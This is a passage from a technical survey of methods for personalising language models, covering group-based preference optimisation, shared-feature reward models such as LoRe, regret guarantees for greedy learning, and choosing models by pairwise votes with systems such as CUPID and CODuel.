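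One group saw summaries made by an earlier method, HIGHLIGHTS. For each agent separately, it selects the moments when the agent's best action is furthest ahead of the next best, according to the agent's own estimates. Two good agents may well act alike at those moments, even if they play differently elsewhere.

The other group saw summaries made by Amitai and Amir's method, DISAGREEMENTS. One of the two agents plays while the program checks at every step what the other would do. When they disagree, the program lets the second agent play on alone for a few steps and measures how much better one agent's final position is than the other's. The agents then swap roles. The summary shows the five disagreements with the largest gaps, with both agents on screen at once.

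People who saw the disagreements chose the better player significantly more often for all three pairs, including the two agents with nearly equal scores (p = 0.018). Those who saw separate summaries struggled, and some thought the best agent was indecisive. Amitai and Amir suspect that this impression came from a single clip in which the agent's frog hops back and forth between logs. The two groups were about equally confident in their answers, so people apparently did not notice when a summary had misled them.

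A second experiment is closer to personalisation, because participants judged the agents' priorities rather than their skill. Amitai and Amir trained cars on a motorway to value different things, such as speed or distance from other vehicles. Forty-five people saw both kinds of summary and said which car showed more of a given trait. DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better on one of the two comparisons (p = 0.014), but mostly because the separate summary of one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane. On one question in the other comparison, DISAGREEMENTS did somewhat worse, though not significantly. Its clips showed a car driving fast with an empty lane ahead, which made the car look careless about keeping its distance. Most people found the two methods equally helpful.

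These summaries make the differences between two agents easy to see by putting both in the same situation, but they select the largest differences and do not show how often each one arises. Weighted sets give the right averages but may show two policies in unrelated situations. A designer could combine the two approaches by choosing, from the many valid weighted sets, a pair that places both policies in similar situations.

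Showing what usually happens can also mislead people. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) compared two ways of summarising how a team of agents divides up its tasks. Every participant used both and answered 12 questions. The baseline showed each agent's most likely task sequence side by side. Participants answered questions about coordination better with the other method, which the researchers had designed for teams. The researchers point out that each agent's most likely sequence may not combine with the others into the team's most likely behaviour.

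### Training on groups of responses

Sets can also serve as training data. If a user asks a model for a random digit, 3 is no better an answer than 5, but ten varied digits are better than ten sevens. Wang, Zhao and colleagues therefore train models on preferences between groups of responses to the same prompt (*Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, 2025).

They start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues that trains a policy from comparisons without a separate reward model. Let $\ell(y) = \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ measure how much more likely the policy makes a response than the reference does. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, DPO minimises

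$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\ell(y_w) - \beta\,\ell(y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The multi-sample version, mDPO, replaces each $\ell$ with its average over a group, written $\bar\ell$:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\bar\ell(G_w) - \beta\,\bar\ell(G_l)\big).$$

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) is a variant that pushes the gap towards a fixed target, to keep the policy from overfitting the comparisons. Its multi-sample version, mIPO, minimises

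$$\left(\bar\ell(G_w) - \bar\ell(G_l) - \tfrac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2,$$

where τ sets the target. A small sample makes this squared error too large on average, by an amount that the spread within each group reveals, so mIPO can subtract the excess. The mDPO loss has no equally simple correction, although its bias shrinks as the groups grow.

In the first experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3-8B to pick random integers from a range, using about 3,000 pairs of groups of outputs. The preferred groups were spread evenly and the rejected ones were not. On 100 test prompts, mIPO's choices were more evenly spread than IPO's 95% of the time, and mDPO's were more even than DPO's 80% of the time. DPO and IPO, which train on single responses, already beat the baseline model 99% and 98% of the time.

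The aim of the second experiment was to reduce bias in Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. For each of 40 occupations, the preferred group contained six images, one for every combination of three races and two genders, and the rejected images came from the original model. The diversity index in the table is the chance that two images drawn at random fall into different categories, averaged over ten other occupations.

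| | Original | Fine-tuned on the preferred images | DPO | mDPO | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.110 | 0.318 | 0.283 | 0.353 | 0.5 |
| Race | 0.124 | 0.454 | 0.447 | 0.516 | 0.667 |

A gender index of 0.110 corresponds to a split of about 94 to 6, and 0.353 to about 77 to 23. Group comparisons gave the best result, but simply fine-tuning the model on the balanced images achieved about 85% of the improvement.

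The third experiment tested fiction writing. For more than 8,000 prompts, the preferred group contained stories by Llama 3-8B in five assigned genres, and the rejected group contained stories by the older Llama 2-7B with no assigned genre. GPT-4o identified the genres of the trained models' stories and scored their quality out of 14. The first row below shows how far the genre mix was from even, so lower is better.

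| | DPO | mDPO, groups of 3 | mDPO, groups of 5 | IPO | mIPO, groups of 3 | mIPO, groups of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from an even mix | 0.170 | 0.126 | 0.142 | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.050 |
| Quality | 10.57 | 10.67 | 11.48 | 10.62 | 11.19 | 10.81 |

Group training did better on both measures, but for each method, the group size that gave the most even mix did not give the best stories. The comparison also favours group training, because the group methods used three or five stories from each side per prompt while the single-response methods used one.

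Larger groups can also make unreliable labels more accurate. Wang and colleagues assumed that responses from Llama 3-70B were better than those from the 8B model, which is true on average but not in every case. If such a label is right 69% of the time for single responses, it would be right about 87% of the time when comparing the average quality of groups of five, assuming the responses' quality is independent and normally distributed. Models trained on larger groups mostly won more often. But when GPT-4o labelled the groups directly, to simulate labels without noise, the advantage largely disappeared. On this task, the benefit seems to have come from averaging out bad labels.

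Other studies support using more responses per prompt. *Multi-Preference Optimization* (2024) proves, under assumptions that include independent sampling, that training on more accepted and rejected responses reduces bias in attributes such as length. *GroupDPO* (2026) reports that group training consistently beat training on single pairs across several domains. It also notes that processing a whole group together takes so much memory that earlier studies had to keep their groups small.

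### Rewarding a set as a set

mDPO scores each group by the average score of its members, which limits what it can learn, however many groups it sees. Suppose a user of the travel assistant prefers a pair with one short answer and one kind answer to two short answers, and also to two kind ones. The first preference requires the kind answer to score higher than the short one, and the second requires it to score lower, so no scores can fit both. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that maximising the average reward of a set's members is the same problem as ordinary reinforcement learning.

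Group training can still increase diversity, because the rejected groups contain too many copies of the common answer and the loss lowers that answer's probability. But the loss does not ensure an even split. Suppose the reference gives the short answer 90% of the time, every preferred pair has one short answer and one kind answer, and the rejected pairs are random draws from the reference. With β = 1, the mDPO loss is lowest when the policy gives the kind answer 99.9% of the time. An even split would require β = 4. For the random numbers, Wang and colleagues added a term that raises the probability of the preferred responses, to stop the model from choosing numbers outside the range. The term also moves the model towards the even spread of those responses. *GroupDPO* found that a similar term makes group training more stable.

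The alternative is a reward that depends on the set as a whole. Hamid and colleagues multiply the average reward of a set by a measure of its diversity and give every run in the set the same credit. *SetPO* (2026) instead credits each response for how much it adds to the set's diversity.

Standard training methods can cancel out such a reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way to train language models, samples several responses to a prompt and credits each with the amount by which its reward exceeds the group's average. If the reward includes a bonus for differing from the rest of the group, both responses in a group of two receive the same bonus, and subtracting the average removes it. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a bonus keeps only a third of its intended weight in groups of four, three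 sevenths in groups of eight, and less than half in groups of any size. The paper's correction, Team-GRPO, credits each response with the change it makes to the group's average reward.

Gao and colleagues tested both methods on survey questions from GlobalOpinionQA, where the goal was to match the distribution of people's answers. With two samples per question, GRPO converged on the majority answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. Team-GRPO reduced the error to 0.08.

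## The case for comparing single responses

Comparing two replies is easy for a user. Ana reads both and picks one, and doesn't have to picture a whole policy or interpret percentages. People will also make such comparisons in large numbers. Bose and colleagues use a dataset in which 40 annotators compared an average of about 4,000 pairs of Reddit post summaries each. They also use PRISM, which records feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on their conversations with 21 language models.

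But each answer covers only one pair of responses, so the case for comparing single responses depends on using that answer to infer preferences on other prompts and the preferences of other users.

### Sharing features between users

A *shared-feature model* does both. It gives every response y to a prompt x a short list of features, φ(x, y), which is the same for everyone. User i's reward is then a personal weighting of those features:

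$$r_i(x, y) = \langle w_i,\ \phi(x, y)\rangle.$$

Brevity and warmth are features in this sense, and Ana's weights on them are (0.75, 0.25). But here the learner has to work out the features from people's choices, and nobody needs to name them.

Once the learner has the features, Ana can compare one pair of responses for each of nine prompts instead of comparing the same pair nine times. If each pair poses the same tradeoff between brevity and warmth as the short and kind answers, the majority of her answers is just as reliable, and the result applies to every prompt she types.

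LoRe, the method of Bose and colleagues, adapts this idea from recommender systems, where users' rewards form a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. If a few underlying tastes explain everyone's rewards, every row is a mixture of the same few rows, and the learner can fill in the table from a small share of its cells. A language model can produce far too many replies for each to have a column, so LoRe learns a function that computes a reply's value in each of those few rows from its text.

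The first stage fits the features and the weights of N existing users together. Each user i supplies a set $D_i$ of comparisons, in which she chose $y_c$ and rejected $y_r$, and LoRe minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\in D_i}\log\left(1+e^{-\langle w_i,\ \phi(x,y_c)-\phi(x,y_r)\rangle}\right).$$

LoRe's first stage is the Bradley–Terry fit from earlier, with one weight vector per user. It requires a record of who made each choice. In the second stage, a new user answers a few questions, and LoRe fits her weights while holding the features fixed.

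In the experiments, an existing reward model turns each prompt-response pair into 4,096 numbers, and LoRe's features are weighted sums of those numbers. With five features, for example, a new user adds only five unknowns, whereas a separate reward for her would add 4,096.

A few comparisons can still mislead. Suppose Ana answers three questions like the one about the cancelled flight. There is a 39% chance that she chooses the shorter reply all three times, and the best-fitting weights are then (1, 0), as if she did not care about warmth at all. There is a 43% chance that she chooses it twice, which gives weights of about (0.67, 0.33). In the remaining 18% of cases, the fitted weights favour warmth. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns of the first kind of error, noting that a reward trained only on one person's past feedback may exaggerate her preferences.

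### How well LoRe predicts choices

Bose and colleagues compared LoRe with a single Bradley–Terry reward for everyone and with two earlier personalised methods, VPL and PAL. They measured how often each method correctly predicted which of two responses a new user would prefer. VPL uses a neural network to turn a user's comparisons into a hidden code, and its reward depends on that code. PAL represents each user by an ideal point and scores responses by how they relate to it.

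| Data | Comparisons per new user | One reward for all | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse users | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| PersonalLLM, moderately diverse users | 9 | 87.2% | 84.1% | 87.1% | 93.6% |
| PersonalLLM, similar users | 9 | 93.1% | 92.8% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Reddit summaries | 50 | 64.3% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | about 4 | 61.0% | 58.2% | 59.0% | 71.0% |

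LoRe is best in every row, but the PersonalLLM rows favour it. PersonalLLM's users are simulated, and each user's reward is a weighted mixture of scores from ten existing reward models, which is the form LoRe assumes. Each comparison also pairs a user's highest-scored response with their lowest-scored one, so the choices are easy.

The Reddit and PRISM users are real. On the Reddit data, LoRe beats the single reward by 2.4 points when each existing user has supplied 150 comparisons and by 6.2 points when each has supplied 100. Its ten-point gain on PRISM is more surprising. If everyone had the same weights, LoRe's features would reduce to a single reward like the baseline, so nearly all of that gain must come from about four answers per person. This makes the PRISM result the one that most needs replication.

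All these figures measure prediction. Bose and colleagues propose producing personalised replies by training one language model per feature and blending the models according to the user's weights, but they do not test this. They point out that nobody can go back to the people in an old dataset and ask what they think of new replies.

### A guarantee for greedy learning

LoRe works with a fixed set of comparisons. Kang analyses a learner that uses the same kind of model but collects comparisons as it goes. In each round:

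1. A user and a prompt arrive at random.
2. The learner samples two or more responses from its current policy for that user.
3. The user picks the best one.
4. The learner refits the shared features and everyone's weights to all the choices made so far.
5. It sets each user's policy to the reference policy multiplied by exp(estimated reward/β) and renormalised, as in the solution to the penalised problem.

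The learner is *greedy* because it always acts on its current estimate and never tries a response just to learn about it. It still keeps learning because the last step assigns a nonzero probability to every response that the reference policy could give. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and β = 1, every response keeps at least e⁻², or about 14%, of its reference probability.

Kang's main theorem bounds the total regret by a constant, however long the learner runs, if users are diverse in a particular sense. Regret here depends only on the response the learner ranks first; if it includes the KL penalty, it can keep growing. The proof shows that the probability of a mistake that adds regret falls exponentially with the number of rounds, so the total expected regret is finite.

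A similar result holds for a fixed dataset of responses sampled from the reference policy. Reducing the expected regret to ε takes a number of comparisons proportional to log(1/ε), so each halving of the regret requires the same number of additional comparisons. If the number grew as 1/ε instead, each halving would double the size of the dataset required.

These guarantees rest on strong assumptions:

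- Every user's best response to every prompt beats the runner-up by at least a fixed margin.
- The features and weights come from a compact class, meaning roughly that they stay within fixed bounds and that small changes in them make small changes in the rewards. The true rewards belong to this class.
- The set of users is finite and fixed, and the learner always finds the best-fitting model exactly.

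The margin is the hardest of these to accept for a language model, because changing one word of the best reply usually leaves a reply that is almost as good. Kang answers that annotators often disagree about close pairs, so it is natural to treat imperceptible differences as no difference.

The bound on regret is finite but can be enormous. With two responses per question, rewards between −1 and 1, β = 1, and every other constant at its most favourable, the bound is still as large as the regret from 4.7 million rounds of the worst possible recommendations. At β = 0.5, it rises to about 14 billion rounds, because the policy can move further from the reference and may then give some informative responses very rarely.

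### What user diversity means

Suppose every user is like Ana, and the learner scores some reply's brevity 1 too high and its warmth 3 too low. This error changes Ana's reward by 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, so the learner can never detect it from her choices. It changes Ben's reward by 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 3 = −2, so the learner would soon detect it from his.

In the general case, let p be the true model and q a candidate. Let g(x, y) be the difference between their features, after shifting each model's features to average zero under the reference policy. Let $G_p = \mathbb{E}[w_i w_i^\top]$, where $w_i$ is user i's true weight vector and the average is over users. If q has every user's weights right, the mean squared error in its rewards is $\mathbb{E}[g^\top G_p\, g]$.

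Under the assumptions above, the average loss from a candidate's recommendations is either zero or at least some fixed amount. Let $Q_r(p)$ be the candidates that reach this amount even though their weights for every user are within r of the true ones. The user-diversity condition is

$$\liminf_{r \to 0}\ \inf_{p}\ \inf_{q \in Q_r(p)} \mathbb{E}\left[g^\top G_p\, g\right] > 0.$$

If a model has nearly correct weights and gets every user's rewards almost right, it cannot make poor recommendations. Kang proves that this holds if $G_p$ has full rank for every possible truth, which means that every error in the features affects at least one user's rewards.

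Full rank is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose replies also differ in formality, and neither Ana nor Ben cares about it. Their weights are (0.75, 0.25, 0) and (0.25, 0.75, 0), and with equal numbers of each,

$$G_p = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3125 & 0.1875 & 0 \\ 0.1875 & 0.3125 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The row of zeros means that no choice by either user can reveal an error about formality. But such an error causes no regret, because it does not affect which reply is best for either user. The condition does not cover it because it applies only to errors that cause regret.

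The missing feature matters when a new user arrives. Eve's weights are 0.25 for brevity, 0.25 for warmth and 0.5 for formality. She sees two replies that each score 2 for brevity and 2 for warmth, but one scores 3 for formality and the other 1. The formal reply is worth 2.5 to her and the casual one 1.5, so she picks the formal one 73% of the time. A system that learned only brevity and warmth from Ana and Ben predicts 50%, and adjusting her weights on those two features cannot change that. Kang's theorem does not cover Eve because it fixes the set of users in advance, whereas LoRe is meant for new users like her.

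Kang also proves a converse. If the diversity condition fails, worst-case regret grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds for any learner that keeps every response's probability within a fixed factor of its reference probability. The proof uses two possible truths that lead users to make almost the same choices but call for different recommendations. A learner needs a very long time to tell them apart, and until then it must recommend badly under one of them.

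This converse seems to have no cases to apply to, because the margin and compactness assumptions already imply the diversity condition. Under those assumptions alone, the theorem for fixed datasets proves that any model that makes poor recommendations fits the data worse than the truth does by at least a fixed amount. An appendix theorem shows that such an amount exists exactly when the diversity condition holds. If two truths could be almost indistinguishable and still differ in their best reply, that reply would have to be almost tied with another, and the margin rules out such ties.

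The theorem therefore shows that greedy learning eventually succeeds for a fixed group of users with clear favourites, but it does not show which groups personalisation works for.

### Kang's simulations

Kang simulated ten users, each with 100 prompts and 100 possible responses to each prompt. Rewards depended on ten hidden features, and the best response's reward was always at least 1 higher than the next best. The learner ran for 400,000 rounds at each of three settings.

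| β | Total regret | Regret added after round 200,000 | Round of last mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37,805 | 0 | 102,781 |
| 1 | 40,902 | 272 | 379,720 |
| 0.5 | 41,362 | 11 | 225,496 |

Regret levelled off, as the theorem predicts, and the choice of β mattered far less than the bound suggests. One reason may be that the simulated learner drew one response in each pair from its own policy and the other uniformly at random, which adds exploration that the greedy learner in the theorem lacks.

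The learner also needed many answers. Even in the run where mistakes stopped earliest, the last mistake came after about 10,000 questions per user. With ten users and ten features, each user could in effect have her own feature, so this experiment does not test whether sharing helps.

A second set of simulations used fixed datasets with 10, 50 and 100 users and the same number of features, so the larger groups did have to share. For all three group sizes, regret fell roughly exponentially as the data grew to 100,000 comparisons. Kang reports no simulation of a group that lacks diversity, so the experiments do not show what difference diversity makes.

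### Choosing the questions

A learner can also save the user's time by choosing which responses to show her. *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* proposes MPG-DPO, a method that avoids questions whose answers follow from earlier answers.

Suppose Ana has chosen the short answer, which scores (3, 1) for brevity and warmth, over the kind one, which scores (1, 3). She must value brevity at least as much as warmth. She has also chosen a reply scoring (1, 5) over one scoring (2, 1), so she values brevity at most four times as much. Asking her to compare (3, 2) with (2, 3) is now unnecessary, because every weighting consistent with her choices favours the first. Asking her to compare (4, 1) with (2, 5) is still useful, since she will prefer the first only if she values brevity more than twice as much as warmth.

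MPG-DPO applies this reasoning to five scores from an evaluator model that takes little compute to run: correctness, completeness, clarity, conciseness and reasoning quality. For each prompt, the language model generates eight responses, and a regression model predicts their scores with margins of error. The method discards any response that is confidently predicted to be worse than another under every weighting not yet ruled out. From the rest, it picks the pair on which those weightings disagree most strongly, asks the user to choose, and updates both the weightings and the language model. To allow for noise, it ignores any answer that strongly contradicts all the user's earlier ones.

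The paper's theorem implies that all but about log²T of T questions compare two responses that are both still in contention. Ignoring a constant factor, that leaves 48 wasted questions out of a thousand and 191 out of a million, so waste becomes rare as T grows. Whether a question counts as wasted depends on the weightings the method has inferred so far. The theorem does not guarantee that those weightings are correct, or that the language model reaches a given quality after a given number of questions.

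In experiments with three 7-billion-parameter models, MPG-DPO beat the strongest alternative by 0.6 to 1.3 points on all four measures. With Qwen2.5-7B, for example, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a judge model compares responses, was 60.7%, compared with 59.0% for ordinary online DPO. Every part of the method seems to matter, since removing any one of three components brought that win rate back to within 0.2 points of ordinary online DPO.

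The evidence about personalisation is weaker. Three other language models stood in for users with different tastes. Each made the choices used for training and then judged the results. MPG-DPO led the best alternative by 0.9 and 1.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 for two of these judges, but by only 0.1 for the third, well within the variation between runs. The alternatives were also trained on the same judge's choices, so the test compares ways of choosing questions and does not measure what personalisation adds.

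In *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026) plan all the questions in advance. They start from the *Fisher information*, which measures how precisely a set of answers can determine the user's weights. Before the learner knows anything about the user, the information from one question is roughly the covariance of the features of the options offered. A choice between options that do not differ on a feature therefore gives no information about its weight.

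Ten questions about pairs that differ by 2 in brevity alone would estimate the weight on brevity with a standard error of about 0.32 but leave the weight on warmth unknown. Splitting the questions evenly between brevity and warmth would give a standard error of about 0.45 on each weight.

In the main version of Schacht and colleagues' method, several policies each build a different prompt for an image generator, one phrase at a time. The user sees the resulting images side by side and picks the best at every stage. She never judges the policies themselves, which exist only to produce informative images. The program optimises how often each policy uses each phrase. They prove that this optimisation problem is concave, so a standard algorithm finds the best plan without searching every possible prompt. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the expected squared error in the estimated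 weights is at most a constant times the inverse of the information.

In a test of the method without human users, GPT-4.1-mini played users who wanted one of ten styles, such as noir or watercolour, and chose among four images at a time. The learned weights predicted about 60% of its choices on new questions, against 25% for guessing. Accuracy stayed near that level with as few as 60 training choices, but when questions were chosen at random, it fell as the data shrank.

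Neither method uses the choices of earlier users, and LoRe does not choose its questions. Combining the two could reduce the number of questions further. Bose and colleagues mention active data collection as future work.

### When one reward does as well

Rezk and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, conclude that researchers have been optimising measures that fail to predict how personalised systems perform in use. Their study is the basis for Kang's remark that non-personalised baselines often do as well or better. The remark applies both to predicting preferences and to the quality of the final responses.

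LoRe's own experiments partly support them. For new users, the single reward did about as well as VPL and PAL on most of the PersonalLLM data, and it beat both on PRISM. On the Reddit summaries, it beat both when each existing user had supplied 150 comparisons, but lost to both with 100. LoRe is the exception among the personalised methods, but its advantage over the single reward is only in prediction.

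A reward model can predict choices well and still select bad replies. Suppose it badly overrates one reply in a hundred and ranks all the others correctly. It will misrank at most about 2% of randomly drawn pairs, but if the system generates 100 replies and delivers the highest-scoring one, the user will get an overrated reply 63% of the time. *One Adapts to Any* argues that personal rewards are especially prone to such errors because they come from limited and possibly narrow feedback.

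The features may also be too crude. Ana may want a short answer when her flight is cancelled and a long one when she is planning a holiday, and one fixed weight on brevity cannot represent both preferences. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) criticise existing personal reward models for reducing preferences that vary with the situation to a small, fixed set of principles. A shared-feature model could include "brevity in an emergency" as a separate feature, but it would need more comparisons to fit each user.

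General reward models still often misjudge individual preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested a range of reward models on personal preferences in three domains, and the best, Gemini-3-Flash, did not exceed 76% accuracy in any of them. Larger models were not always more accurate. In one family, the version with 20 billion parameters did worse than the one with 7 billion in all three domains.

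Kang's condition explains only part of this mixed record. It suggests why a system trained on people with similar tastes might fail someone like Eve. But the theorem concerns what happens after enough rounds, whereas the PRISM users made about four comparisons each. The theorem also does not compare personalised learning with a single reward, so it cannot show how much personalisation helps.

That gain depends on how much users disagree. On PersonalLLM, LoRe beat the single reward by 6.9 points for very diverse users but only 3.0 for similar ones. If people want much the same thing, a single reward trained on everyone's choices already suits each of them well, and errors in fitting each person's weights can easily outweigh the benefit of personalisation.

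## Ranking policies by votes on single responses

Some methods choose between whole policies but ask users only about single responses. The policies may be different language models, or one model with different sets of instructions. The user types a prompt, reads one response from each of two policies, and votes for the one she prefers. The learner adds up the votes to decide which policy suits her.

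Votes on single responses are as easy to collect as any other comparison of responses. The learner doesn't need a list of objectives, a value vector for each policy or a model of how the policies work. But each vote depends partly on chance, because either policy might have given a different response and the user might have typed a different prompt.

### Win rate

The *win rate* of a policy π against a policy π′ is the probability that the voter prefers a response drawn from π to a response drawn from π′. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, write it as an average over prompts x and over both policies' responses:

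$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x),\; y' \sim \pi'(\cdot|x)}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big].$$

The win rates of two policies against each other add up to 100%, and the policy with more than 50% beats the other. Munos and colleagues use a randomly chosen person as the voter, but personalisation uses one particular user.

Ana, for example, picks the short answer over the kind one 73% of the time. Suppose she compares an assistant that always gives the short answer with the current one, which gives it 20% of the time. In 20% of the comparisons both answers are short, so she picks at random. The always-short assistant therefore has a win rate of 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 73% = 68%. The assistant tuned for her at β = 1, which gives the short answer 40% of the time, wins only 55% of its comparisons with the current one, because the two give the same answer more than half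 the time and Ana's votes are noisy in the rest.

### How many votes one comparison takes

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple estimate. After n independent votes, the observed share of wins is within ε of the true win rate with a probability of at least $1 - 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Reaching 95% takes

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 40}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

votes. To separate a win rate of 55% from 50%, ε must be 0.05, which takes 738 votes. For a win rate of 70%, ε is 0.2 and 47 votes are enough. Halving the gap quadruples the number of votes.

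In the model of Shao and colleagues, a single error-free answer from the user settles the same question. With five objectives, their whole procedure takes at most 44 answers, fewer than the 47 votes needed for one fairly easy comparison between two policies. But to give an error-free answer, the user must know how both policies behave, even on prompts she has never typed, whereas to vote she only has to read two texts.

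The number of votes needed rises quickly with the number of policies. Sixteen policies form 120 pairs, which at 738 votes per pair would require 88,560 votes, far more than one person will cast.

Research on dueling bandits addressed this problem before it arose for language models. Busa-Fekete and colleagues used dueling bandits to compare and rank whole policies in 2013 and 2014. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), a survey, describes their 2013 method as a race in which the learner accepts clearly good options and rejects clearly bad ones as votes arrive. The number of votes grows with the square of the number of options, because the method assumes no pattern in the win rates and may have to estimate one for every pair.

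In reinforcement learning, each vote compares one trajectory from each policy. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) runs two trajectories per round and collects one preference between them. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) uses such preferences from an imperfect judge to identify the best policy. According to the review *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), learning a policy directly from preferences can take so many samples that some methods estimate a reward first.

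### CUPID: matching a user to a language model

One way to save votes is to let a vote about one model count towards similar models. Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake (2026), in *CUPID in the Model Zoo*, do this for a user who wants one language model for a continuing job, such as supporting a small clinic, but doesn't know which of the many available models would suit her. In each round of their system, CUPID:

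1. The system scores every model and picks the two with the highest scores.
2. Both models answer the user's prompt, and she votes. She can add a remark, such as that she needs a cheaper model.
3. The system updates its estimate of each model's value to her. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar models tend to have similar values.
4. It also updates its belief about her hidden objectives, giving more weight to those that made her vote likely.
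5. Another language model reads her remark and marks the models that fit it. These get a bonus in the next round.

The system scores each model by its estimated value, averaged over the objectives the user may have. It adds a bonus for uncertainty, so that it also tries models it has little data on, and subtracts a penalty for price. The penalty grows when spending is faster than the user's budget allows and shrinks to zero when spending is slower.

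Nguyen and colleagues first tested CUPID on 20 simulated users and 25 OpenAI models. Each user had a hidden list of five to nine requirements, such as a maximum price or the ability to read images. CUPID settled on a suitable model in every run, after an average of 1 to 2.4 rounds depending on the list. A simple baseline, which usually picks the current top-ranked model and sometimes picks one at random, succeeded in 80% to 100% of runs.

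This is consistent with the estimate of 738 votes. The simulated voter was a language model that compared the two models' specifications and never read their responses, so its votes had little of the noise that makes real comparisons require so many votes. The voter also named an unmet requirement after each round, although CUPID still succeeded every time without these remarks. One list of requirements was so easy to satisfy that 10 of the 25 models met it.

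In the second test, 51 people each used CUPID alongside a variant of LMArena, a public site that ranks language models by users' votes, without knowing which system was which. After the voting, each system selected a model. Participants tried both models on new prompts and rated them for quality and for keeping to the budget, so they were judging whole policies from their own experience.

| What guided the choice | People | Quality: CUPID better / tied / worse | Budget: CUPID better / tied / worse |
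|---|---|---|---|
| A list of requirements | 14 | 36% / 7% / 57% | 50% / 43% / 7% |
| A subject such as mathematics | 12 | 17% / 33% / 50% | 58% / 25% / 17% |
| Participants' own wishes, for text | 15 | 67% / 20% / 13% | 60% / 27% / 13% |
| Participants' own wishes, for images | 10 | 50% / 40% / 10% | 70% / 20% / 10% |
| All | 51 | 43% / 24% / 33% | 59% / 29% / 12% |

The overall difference in quality could easily be due to chance (p = 0.496), but the advantage on budget is clear (p < 0.001). Participants saw what each system had spent before they rated it, so their budget ratings partly reflect that information. Nguyen and colleagues argue that CUPID's advantage in quality grows as users' goals become harder to state. The results in the table are consistent with that claim, but the groups are small and the difference in quality is not significant in any of them. The participants were also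 young (22 on average) and came from professional and academic networks.

### CODuel: learning from earlier users

A learner can also use earlier users' votes, as LoRe does. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) considers a learner that starts with no data and is penalised for every poor answer it shows. The paper's example is a tutor with six personas, each a different set of instructions for the same model. One persona writes rigorous proofs, and another asks guiding questions. Students arrive one at a time, ask 24 questions each and leave. For every question, the student sees answers from two personas and picks one.

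In the learner's model, a student's value for a persona has two parts. One is a constant liking for that persona. The other is a personal weight multiplied by a score for how well the persona suits the question, which a separate model computes before the tutor writes any answers. The learner therefore has seven unknown numbers to estimate for each student. The method, CODuel, works as follows:

1. It fits a distribution of these numbers to the students who have finished, and starts each new student from that distribution.
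2. After every vote, it updates its estimate for the current student.
3. For each pair of personas, it adds the expected loss on the current question to the expected loss on the student's remaining questions, taking into account what the vote would reveal. It shows the pair with the lowest total.
4. It relies on the distribution only while doing so predicts finished students' votes better than starting afresh with each student. Otherwise it treats the new student as a blank slate.

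The loss on a question is the sum of the gaps between each displayed answer and the best available one. If the best answer is worth 0.9 and the student sees answers worth 0.9 and 0.7, the loss is 0.2. Some loss is unavoidable because the second answer has to come from a different persona. Showing random pairs adds avoidable loss, and the table shows how much of it each method removed across three groups of 350 students.

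| | New written profiles | Combinations of traits | Traits plus personal quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single pair for everyone | 5% | 17% | 22% |
| CODuel without earlier students' votes | 30% | 27% | 28% |
| Best rival method | 33% | 38% | 38% |
| CODuel | 48% | 44% | 46% |
| Best pair for each student, chosen in hindsight | 76% | 66% | 68% |
| Best rule for each student, chosen in hindsight | 85% | 81% | 82% |

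Showing everyone the same pair helps little, so the simulated students differed in taste. The last two rows suggest that knowing a student's favourite personas matters more than adapting the pair to each question. Earlier students' votes account for much of CODuel's lead, and they help later students more. Compared with the version without those votes, avoidable loss was 14% to 16% lower for the first quarter of students and 27% to 31% lower for the last quarter.

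Relying on earlier students can worsen results if users have nothing in common. In a simulation of such a population, CODuel did about as well as the version that starts from scratch. Without the check in the fourth step, its avoidable loss was 13% higher. Looking ahead to later questions made no clear difference.

In all of these tests, a language model simulated the students from written profiles, in place of real students. Its choices supplied both the votes and the values that determined the loss. As a check, two of the researchers judged 204 of the comparisons. The model's choices matched one researcher's 74% of the time and the other's 73%, while the two researchers agreed with each other 70% of the time. CODuel also came first when a second model simulated the students. Puech and colleagues add that the answers students prefer may not be the ones that teach them most.

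### Finding the best of K policies

A learner can also use fewer votes by asking only about the most informative pairs. *Adaptive Simulation Experiment for Large Language Model Policy Optimization* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy as a combination of standing instructions, safety filters and sampling settings. Four sets of instructions, four filters and two temperatures would make K = 32 policies.

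With μ(i, j) for the win rate of policy i against policy j, they define the best policy as

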